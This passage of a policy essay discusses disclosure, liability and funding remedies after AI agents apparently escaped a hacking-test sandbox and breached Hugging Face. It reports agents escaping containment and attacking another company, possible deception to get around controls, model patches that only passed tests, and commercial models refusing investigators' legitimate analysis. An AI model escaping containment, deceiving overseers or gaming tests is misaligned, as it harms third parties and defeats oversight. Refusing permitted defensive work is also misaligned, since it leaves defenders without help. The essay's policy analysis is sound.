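On this reasoning, withholding a report from researchers may not keep it from claimants, so a developer loses less by publishing than its lawyers might expect. OpenAI's position resembles Capital One's in that OpenAI describes CrowdStrike, a security company that helped it investigate, as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". OpenAI might try to withhold CrowdStrike's written analysis on that basis, but the same argument wouldn't cover the logs and transcripts, because they existed before any lawyer became involved and telling a lawyer about a fact doesn't make the fact confidential.

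Companies can respond to such rulings by writing less down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators, and reported in 2023 that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. This makes it harder for the company to learn from a breach. Companies can instead run two investigations, as the retailer Target did after its 2013 data breach. One team worked for the lawyers, and another investigated for ordinary business purposes. In 2015 a court let Target withhold most of the first team's work, partly because the claimants could get the facts from the second.

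### How air-accident investigators handle this

Aviation has dealt with the same conflict for decades. Under international rules, air-accident investigations exist only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes the flight recorders, and airlines can't choose which parts of the recordings it gets. The airline and the manufacturer can contribute engineers who know the aircraft, but the board excludes their lawyers and insurers. Investigators normally produce a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year.

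Congress also bars claimants from using the board's report, including its conclusions on the cause, in a lawsuit for damages. They can use the factual reports its investigators write. The board can't publish the cockpit voice recording, but it does publish a transcript of the relevant parts. These rules answer the objection about lawsuits without depriving victims of evidence, because claimants get the facts but have to prove fault themselves.

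The last objection is that forced openness will discourage companies from volunteering anything. METR's investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for saying so, but their admission also shows the weakness of an investigation that depends on the developer's invitation, as an NTSB investigation of an airline does not.

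Aviation relies on voluntary reporting for less serious events. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA-run programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within 10 days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Similarly, AI developers could report confidentially when an agent probes its sandbox, but face a compulsory investigation when one breaks into another company.

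Flying has become far safer since these practices began, but better engines, navigation and training all contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the investigations. The comparison with AI is also limited because every airliner carries a standard recorder that investigators know how to read, while each AI developer keeps its own kind of logs.

### Who should get what, and when

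These considerations point towards releasing the record in tiers. The timings below are suggestions, and those for the public follow aviation practice.

| Recipient | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|
| The victim, and any other company or user affected | Everything the agents did on their systems, what they took and where they put it | Within a day of the developer suspecting a link, with updates as it learns more |
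| Independent investigators | The complete record, including reasoning, instructions and alarms, with access to staff, the models and training data | The developer preserves everything at once and opens it within two weeks |
| Vetted defenders | Signs of the attack to look for, then the agents' commands with victims' secrets removed | Warning signs within days, and commands once fixes are available |
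| The public | A timeline, the cause, a redacted sample of transcripts, and a list of what is missing and why | A preliminary account within 30 days and a full one within a year |

The investigators, not the developer, should choose the public sample, and they should do so at random. If 20% of the agents hesitated before joining an attack, a random sample of 100 transcripts would usually give an estimate between about 12% and 28%. That is imprecise, but readers couldn't estimate the share at all from extracts the developer selected.

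By this standard OpenAI was reasonably quick. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, agreed terms with METR nine days later and published its full report in August. It did worse on completeness. The investigators waited until mid-August for most of the transcripts and never got the main model, and outside researchers had to discover some of the other activity themselves.

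A drawback of tiered release is that somebody has to decide who counts as a vetted defender. The developer could favour its customers and exclude its critics, so the investigators or a public body should decide instead.

### What the law already requires

Existing laws on AI incidents might not have required the developer to give Hugging Face the traces, because they mostly require a developer to tell a regulator that an incident happened.

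California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition is narrow and mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, none of which the break-in caused. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.

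The incident might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. But the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so the first condition is probably met, but the second is debatable. Even if OpenAI had to report the incident, the public couldn't obtain the report under California's public records law, and Hugging Face would have no right to it. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

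The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that accompanies the Act gives companies that sign it five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that the rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, because OpenAI never released it. The duty to report may therefore depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale but supplied only about 5% of the agents. This distinction is strange, since an unreleased model with its safeguards off can do as much damage as a released one.

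American states have sought the record more directly. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything about the break-in, including notes that its agent had left itself (Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month. California also issued one, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Delaware followed by early November, a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A subpoena can compel OpenAI to produce material that METR could only request. But the states want evidence for their own investigations and don't have to share it with researchers or Hugging Face.

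The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to giving victims a right to the record. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, including software such as AI. If someone presents enough evidence to make it plausible that a defective product harmed them, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a developer that kept poor logs or withheld them would risk losing the case.

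Hugging Face could not have used the directive even if the break-in had happened a year later, because it compensates only natural persons, not companies. The directive would have been little help to Hugging Face's users either, because it covers data that a product destroys or corrupts, and the agents mostly copied theirs. It also excludes data used for professional purposes.

### When the record is a conversation

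The directive is much better suited to cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to someone's death. The forensic record in those cases is mainly a chat log, and families in the United States have already had to fight over such logs.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions. Soelberg had posted videos of some of the conversations online, but the estate complained that OpenAI had refused to provide the full history. The estate can hardly show what ChatGPT told him in the other conversations without the log, and OpenAI may be the only party that still has it.

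OpenAI has a privacy argument about Soelberg's chats that it lacks for its own agents' traces. The chats may have included private matters unrelated to the killing, and the people asking for them represent his victim. That is a reason to limit who reads them, but a poor reason to withhold them from a court.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, had less trouble getting the evidence because they found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They quoted the conversations in their lawsuit. OpenAI objected that the quotations were selective and needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the judge could read them without Adam's private messages becoming public.

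## Should a developer pay for defences that protect people it did not harm?

Hugging Face has closed the security holes that OpenAI's agents used, but many other organisations have similar ones. Delangue wanted OpenAI to help pay for wider defences. Hugging Face's losses alone can't justify that, because most who would benefit didn't lose anything in the break-in.

### The case for making the developer pay

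A break-in reveals a risk that many organisations share. Before July, a company that handled other people's datasets had little reason to prepare for an attack by hundreds of AI agents. It may now have little time to do so. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported a common view that open models are three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack. On that estimate, anyone could download a similarly capable model by about January 2027, and people can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards.

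Markets also spend too little on shared defences. Suppose 10,000 companies use free software with a flaw that costs them an average of $50 each a year. Fixing it would cost $100,000 and save them $500,000 a year in total, but no single company would spend $100,000 to save itself $50 a year. Economists call the fix a public good because everyone who uses the software benefits, whether or not they paid.

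Companies pay for some of this work. In May 2026, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched a repair project called Lightwell, which *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes as focused on the software that Red Hat's business customers use. That leaves out software that nobody pays for. The Open Source Security Foundation considers current funding inadequate even for the public registries that distribute most free software, according to *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026).

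The last argument is that AI developers profit from models that can find security flaws, while other people bear much of the burden. Poireault reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of internet traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month but was getting roughly 70 by August. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May that Linux's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

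### The case against

OpenSSL would have had just as much extra work if OpenAI's agents had never left their sandbox. That work is therefore a reason to charge every developer of such models, but it doesn't explain why a developer that has had an accident should pay more than one that hasn't.

A payment beyond the victim's loss needs a reason connected with the incident, and there are at least two. Some victims never discover their losses or never claim for them, so a developer that pays only the known victims pays too little. A near miss may also show that the developer was risking something much worse, which is Weil's argument for punitive damages. Both are reasons for OpenAI to pay more, but it would be deterred just as well if the extra money went to the Treasury, so the reason to spend the money on defence is that defence is useful.

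A single developer might also have to pay for a risk that several created. Anthropic's models breached three organisations, and other developers' models will presumably breach organisations too. If the necessary defences cost $200 million and OpenAI accounts for a quarter of the risk, making it pay the full amount would save the others $150 million.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court divided liability among companies that had sold a drug to pregnant women. The drug later caused cancer in some of the women's daughters. The daughters couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. It is less obvious how to divide the cost of defences among AI developers. Dividing it by revenue would ignore how careful each developer is, and dividing it by known incidents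 would punish developers that report incidents.

Finally, a developer that chooses the recipients will be tempted to choose those that bring it good publicity. It might fund a new research centre at a famous university rather than pay someone for a year to check bug reports.

### Which projects are close enough?

Lawyers use "nexus" to mean the required link between the harm and the project that a remedy funds. Federal policy required this link when it allowed polluters to fund environmental projects. For an AI incident, a court or trustee could ask whether the project addresses a weakness that the incident exposed, and whether it helps people who face the same danger as the victim.

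| Possible project | Connection with the July break-in | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Searching public sites for exposed credentials and warning their owners | The agents used credentials they found this way | Strong |
| Making it safer to process strangers' datasets | Datasets could run code on Hugging Face's machines | Strong |
| Finding and fixing flaws in software that keeps AI agents contained | The agents escaped through such flaws | Strong |
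| Fixing free software in general | The agents attacked through software flaws, but mostly not these | Moderate |
| Compute for any project by Hugging Face's users | Depends on the project | Unclear |
| Preparing for engineered pandemics | None | None |

Nexus helps to choose the projects but can't determine how much the developer should pay. Delangue's compute was for cyber defence, which was the right subject, but that doesn't justify $100 million. It would be better to start with a project and work out its cost. If searching for exposed credentials costs $10 million a year, an outsider can check that figure and then argue about OpenAI's share.

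### What happened when class actions paid charities

American courts sometimes send a defendant's money to people it didn't harm. When paying the members of a class action is impractical, a court may let the money go to a charity that serves their interests. Lawyers call this a cy pres ("as near as possible") award.

Some judges strictly enforce the requirement that a remedy relate to the wrong. Kellogg had advertised that its Frosted Mini-Wheats made children more attentive, and customers sued. As part of a settlement, Kellogg agreed to give $5.5 million worth of food to charities that feed the poor. In *Dennis v. Kellogg* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected the settlement because feeding the poor has little to do with false advertising. The judges also complained that the settlement didn't make clear whether the $5.5 million was Kellogg's cost or the food's sale price.

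The nexus test doesn't prevent favouritism, however. Facebook paid $9.5 million to settle a lawsuit over Beacon, a programme that showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends. Lawyers' fees and other costs took about $3 million, and the rest went to a new charity for online privacy, whose three original directors included Facebook's director of public policy. The same appeals court approved the arrangement in *Lane v. Facebook* (2012) because the charity's work matched the complaint. A new institute for AI security with an OpenAI executive on its board would pass the test just as easily.

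Paying the class is sometimes practical even when it first seems not to be. Google agreed to settle a privacy case for $8.5 million. About $5.3 million was to go to six organisations, and the roughly 129 million people in the class were to get nothing. Splitting the $5.3 million equally would have given each of them about four cents. Critics objected that Google already donated to some of the recipients, and that lawyers for the class had attended three of the recipient universities. After the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts on another issue in 2019, Google agreed to a new settlement of $23 million that paid people who filed claims. Each claimant was expected to get several dollars, because most people never file a claim.

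The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges and scholars, recommended in 2010 that courts direct money to class members first wherever practical. The same order makes sense after an AI incident. Before it pays for defences that protect others, OpenAI should compensate Hugging Face and the users whose private data OpenAI's agents copied.

### Oil companies pay before a spill

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund avoids some of these arguments by collecting money in advance. It gets much of its income from a tax on each barrel of oil, which was five cents in 1990 and later rose to nine. All the companies pay, so one unlucky company doesn't have to cover a risk that the whole industry creates.

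The Coast Guard can use the fund to start a clean-up at once. Victims can claim from it if the polluter hasn't settled with them within 90 days, or if nobody knows whose oil it was. The government then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund could have paid for Hugging Face's clean-up while it didn't know whose agent had attacked it.

The Oil Pollution Act also limits what a polluter owes. In 2010, the limit for an offshore rig was $75 million in damages, plus the whole cost of the clean-up. BP waived the limit and eventually paid billions. In any case, the limit doesn't apply to a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules.

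A tax per barrel doesn't reward safety, since a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Recovering the cost of each spill from the polluter does reward safety, but only up to the polluter's liability limit. A fund also needs continued political support, and Congress has let the oil tax lapse more than once.

### Nuclear operators pay for one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents, which are rarer than oil spills but potentially much larger. It collects most of the money afterwards. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With 95 reactors, the total is:

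$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Above that amount the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to decide what to do.

The nuclear industry has never needed the shared payments. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. But the arrangement gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other operators' plants, and after Three Mile Island the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Under a similar scheme for AI, Anthropic would have had a good reason to ask how OpenAI isolated its hacking tests.

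The main weakness of the American nuclear scheme is its limit. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, several times what the scheme could raise. AI developers would also find it harder to spread the cost because there are so few of them. Five developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion to match what the nuclear scheme could raise.

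The oil tax is a better model for funding defences than a promise to pay after an accident, which can compensate victims but doesn't fix any software beforehand. Under any model, a developer that causes an accident should still have to pay for it, because otherwise the fund would make carelessness cheaper.

### Proposals for AI funds

In a 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament suggested a fund to compensate people for damage that no insurance covered. Owners or manufacturers would have to carry insurance, and those who also paid into the fund might get limited liability in return. The EU never set up the fund. Its new Product Liability Directive only allows member states to create schemes, preferably funded without public money, for victims who can't collect because the responsible company is insolvent or nobody is liable.

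Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) goes further and proposes requiring developers to buy government cover against catastrophes too large for private insurers. The government would base each developer's fee on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including people who work for the developers, and would score their answers using a method designed to reward honesty. Unlike a per-barrel tax on oil, the fee would fall when a developer became safer.

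Some of the fees would pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add to their contributions under a formula called quadratic funding. The standard formula gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million (in millions, (√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)² = 16). If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets $4 million ((√4)² = 4), with nothing added. This handles the problem of publicity well, because a project that only its sponsor values gets no public money. It would fail if developers secretly agreed to support one another's favourites, which is a real danger in such a small industry.

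Setting the fees seems harder. Experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, so a developer's bill could depend more on which experts were surveyed than on what the developer did. Weil suggests putting part of any punitive damages into a safety fund. This avoids annual estimates, but it raises no money until someone wins a case.

### What should the money buy?

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, provides some evidence of what defenders lack. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software, and runs its own searches of free software. It offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). At those stated values, the credits were worth 25 times as much as the donations to the people who maintain the software.

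The models found flaws far faster than anyone could fix them. Openwall (2026) relayed Anthropic's May figures for free software, and Luta Security gives the number of candidate flaws at that date. Anthropic (2026) publishes the November figures with a public ledger of its findings.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
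| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled.

Critics have cited a lower number of fixes. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 flaws that the ledger marks as fixed, 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares them with another 4,866 that Anthropic has reported but not marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that the 217 are part of the 629. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch.

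The choice matters for judging whether repairs have stalled. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard has since added 208, so maintainers have kept working. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that the public figures leave out whatever Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Even so, seven out of eight reports have no known patch.

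Some of those reports are false alarms that will never lead to a patch, but someone still has to spend time checking them. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports, 34 of which were public by early November. Of those 34, the project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and still had nine to assess. The models also overstated how severe flaws were. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

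In May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. It launched a free scanning service in October, and acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still short of people to check findings. The service sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. According to *OSS Scanner*, it is meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, so it offers the least to those that need the most help.

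AI can't yet replace engineers in making the repairs, though more of it might help. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the software behaved. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but a bad patch is most dangerous for flaws like these.

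Supplying fixes along with bug reports seems to work better than sending reports alone. The security company Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet, a project connected with OpenAI's Daybreak programme. By August 2026, the project had reported 2,036 possible bugs in 70 codebases, and maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%. That is nearly twice Glasswing's rate in November, though the two projects work on different software and count bugs differently.

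Money could therefore do more good if spent on engineers to deal with reports than on further searches. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year and can deal with two reports a week, clearing Glasswing's backlog of 4,458 would take about 45 engineers a year and cost around $11 million. These assumptions are rough, and maintainers would still need to accept the outside engineers' work. But $11 million is a small fraction of $100 million, and spending another $100 million on searches would make the backlog longer.

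Several groups already organise such work. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, combines duplicate bug reports before they reach maintainers. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that Athena had developed more than 2,000 patches by late June. Akrites, a Linux Foundation project, launched that month. In its *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, supporters including OpenAI and Anthropic promised to provide engineers or pay for them, and agreed to take over critical software that nobody maintains.

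They also chose to measure success by how many patches people install, rather than how many they publish. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A developer that pays for defences as a remedy should accept the same measure. It would then have to pay for routine work, such as helping hospitals and small companies update their systems.

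### Why the OpenAI Foundation's grants don't count

OpenAI's supporters could point out that its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, already funds defences. In March, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, including early payments towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the risks of AI. By early June, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). The grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people.

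The Foundation's cybersecurity plans are sensible. It wants to help important organisations that can't afford the defences large companies buy, and those organisations may well get more from its grants than they would have got from Delangue's compute. But the Foundation planned the grants before the break-in, so if they counted as a remedy, OpenAI would be no worse off for having caused the break-in. Also, nobody harmed in July could insist on receiving any of the money.

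If ordinary philanthropy counted as restitution, a developer could build up credit for accidents it hadn't had yet. An oil company also pays tax into a spill fund before a spill happens, but the law sets the amount, and the company still has to repay the fund for spills it causes.

On 17 August, less than four weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. The timing can be misleading, because the grants fulfilled a promise made in April.

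Philanthropy could become part of a remedy if OpenAI paid to increase it because of the break-in. Suppose the Foundation had planned to give $20 million to cybersecurity projects and OpenAI added $10 million for work on exposed credentials. The remedy would be worth $10 million, even if a press release announced the combined $30 million.

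## Is compute or model access a fair form of payment?

Delangue asked OpenAI for computing power. OpenAI had already admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, and in September it offered usage credits to water utilities, local governments and others. Computing power, trusted access and usage credits help a victim in different ways and cost the developer very different amounts, though people often discuss them as if they were the same.

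### What each one provides

Raw compute is processor time, which the recipient can use to run whatever it likes, including open models. A developer can lend its own machines or pay the recipient's bill at a cloud company, so raw compute is the closest of the three to cash.

Usage credits pay only for the developer's own models. The recipient has to send its data to the developer, whose safeguards may block the request.

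Trusted access relaxes those safeguards for users the developer has approved, but they may still have to pay. For example, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), American government bodies can request its specialised security models, Daybreak Red, only at "standard commercial pricing".

| | Raw compute | Usage credits | Trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the recipient can use | Any it can download or build | The developer's | The developer's, with fewer restrictions |
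| Who receives its data | Nobody, or a cloud company it chooses | The developer | The developer |
| Can safeguards block security work? | Rarely, with an open model | Yes | Less often |
| Main cost to the developer | Processor time | Processor time | Vetting, and the risk of misuse |

Delangue's request was closest to raw compute. But he also wanted his community to use the best closed models, which nobody outside the companies that make them can run on their own machines.

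### Locked out during an attack

Hugging Face's best argument for access comes from its response to the break-in. To work out what the intruder had done, its staff had to show a model the intruder's real commands and attack code. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Delangue says defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged" during an incident.

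Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face estimated that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, within Hugging Face's systems.

The refusals probably slowed Hugging Face's response, but there is no evidence that they made the damage worse. Some later accounts overstated the harm. Perrigo reported that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. By Hugging Face's own account, its alarm system had already flagged the attack, and the company used GLM-5.2 for the analysis. Hugging Face also didn't name the companies whose models refused. If OpenAI wasn't among them, it can hardly owe anything for the refusals.

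OpenAI could also reply that it already had a programme for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, three months before the attack, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations in the programme. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that vetted security companies and researchers were getting a more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Hugging Face could perhaps have applied before it needed help.

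This is a reasonable reply, but a company attacked over a weekend can't wait for approval, and one outside the security business may not think to apply beforehand. OpenAI has since found a better approach for governments. In September, it promised to approve every verified American government body for Daybreak Blue, which offers its mainstream models for ordinary defensive work. Developers could do the same for companies that hold large amounts of other people's code and data. Hugging Face eventually got access, which The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes as use of OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters, but it would have been more useful a week earlier.

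Even with early approval, a victim would still have had to send logs full of working credentials to another company. In July, that company might have been the one whose agents were carrying out the attack. A victim therefore also needs an open model and hardware to run it on, as Hugging Face advised other defenders. This should cost far less than the $100 million Delangue requested. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure thought four small AI computers would be enough to investigate an attack with GLM-5.2. That may be optimistic, but even a large server would cost a tiny fraction of $100 million. A shortage of compute during the attack doesn't explain Delangue's figure, so it has to be justified by the defences his community would build.

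### OpenAI's $1 billion

On 3 September, less than six weeks after Delangue's post, OpenAI made a commitment ten times as large. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI wants recipients to use the access within about six months.

OpenAI gives priority to organisations with limited security resources. These include water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers. OpenAI started with the United States and planned to add partner countries. On 23 September, it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to help defend civilian infrastructure.

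Hugging Face probably isn't the kind of organisation OpenAI meant these credits for, especially after agreeing to a $12.9 billion sale. Some of its users might qualify as open-source maintainers. But nobody is entitled to the credits, because *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says OpenAI doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding or model access.

It is hard to tell how much the $1 billion is worth. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit against OpenAI's own products. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* criticizes OpenAI for giving no list price, without which readers can't tell how large the recipients' discount is.

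A week later, OpenAI offered American governments Daybreak Blue at half the commercial rate. It described this offer as building on the $1 billion commitment, without explaining whether the discounts count towards it. If they do, OpenAI could meet part of the commitment through profitable sales. Suppose a city uses $100,000 of Daybreak at the commercial price and pays half, and that serving the city costs OpenAI $40,000 (an invented figure). OpenAI could report a $50,000 subsidy while making a $10,000 profit. It would give up $50,000 in revenue if the city would otherwise have paid full price, but nothing if the city wouldn't have bought Daybreak at all.

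Free credits would be more generous, and OpenAI has given some. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help. They used these to check their code and to write and test fixes while the water kept running. The credits were useful to recipients who had an urgent problem and staff who could work on it.

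Many of the organisations that qualify for the $1 billion don't have enough staff. The Next Web points out that a rural water authority with a better scanner still has the same two engineers. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that many need workers who understand the physical equipment. The training should help, and OpenAI and a national information-sharing centre are piloting hands-on assistance for public bodies and water systems. But the commitment doesn't give recipients cash to hire anyone, and six months is a short time for a small utility to apply, train its engineers and repair old software.

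OpenAI doesn't link the commitment to the break-in. Its announcement never mentions Hugging Face and justifies the spending by predicting that AI-enabled attacks will soon become much more common. Journalists made the connection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, discusses the commitment alongside the break-in and OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public. Both could have influenced OpenAI, but so could the attacks on water systems.

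The commitment therefore shouldn't count as payment for the July incident. It may still have made Delangue's demand look more affordable, since a company that can offer $1 billion of its own services in six months can probably afford to offer $100 million of them. Raw compute would cost OpenAI more, unless it had idle processors.

### Microsoft's gift to poor schools

The main objection to paying with a company's own product is that it brings the company customers. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's $1 billion puts its models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. A utility that has spent six months training its staff on Daybreak may well keep it when the subsidy ends, even if a competitor's product is better.

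A federal judge faced a similar problem in 2002. Customers across the United States had sued Microsoft, alleging that it had used its monopoly to overcharge them for software. Each customer stood to receive very little, so in November 2001 Microsoft and some of the customers' lawyers proposed helping more than 12,000 of the country's poorest schools instead. Over five years, Microsoft would provide its software, refurbished computers, teacher training and money for a foundation. The parties valued the package at more than $1 billion, but much of that was the price of software that cost Microsoft almost nothing to copy.

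Apple, which sold many computers to schools, objected. Its chief executive, Steve Jobs, was baffled that a penalty for breaking the law would help Microsoft expand in one of the few markets it didn't dominate. Red Hat, which sold a version of Linux, offered to give the schools its own software so Microsoft could spend the money on hardware. By Red Hat's estimate, this would have provided more than a million computers instead of 200,000.

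Judge J. Frederick Motz rejected the settlement in January 2002. He worried that it would flood part of the school market with Microsoft software and second-hand PCs, at the expense of Apple in particular. He also thought the foundation had too little money for support and training, which could have left schools with computers they couldn't afford to use properly. OpenAI's critics have the same worry about scanners and engineers.

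Microsoft's 2003 settlement with Californian customers handled both problems better. It gave them vouchers, worth up to $1.1 billion in total, that they could exchange for cash after buying computers or software from any manufacturer. Two-thirds of the unclaimed amount went to the state's poorer schools, also as vouchers, so the schools could still get computers and could buy them from Apple if they preferred.

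The comparison with Hugging Face is fairly close. Many of its users build and share open models, so $100 million of OpenAI credits would have promoted a closed product to people who had mostly chosen something else. OpenAI's usual terms also forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, which would rule out some of those users' work. Raw compute would have avoided this problem because users could have kept their own tools.

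But switching between AI models is probably easier than moving a school from Windows to Macs. People give most models instructions in ordinary language, and Anthropic offers its own credits through Project Glasswing. The larger danger may come from the products around the model. OpenAI's partners have built its security models into more than 35 products and services, and a small utility could find those much harder to replace.

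### Who benefits from open models?

The choice between compute and credits became part of a wider dispute the week Delangue made his request. On 27 July, Nvidia and dozens of other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. Its members included Hugging Face and JFrog, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Constantin described OpenAI and Hugging Face as on opposite sides of the dispute.

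NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses the July break-in as its main example. It argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, and that relying on a few closed systems gives everyone the same points of failure. The alliance accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but says closed models have risks too. The break-in supports this, since closed models carried it out.

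The two sides were closer than the membership suggests. Nvidia wrote that the world needs both open and closed models, and OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never wanted to ban open models. He called for government testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He has also argued that a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

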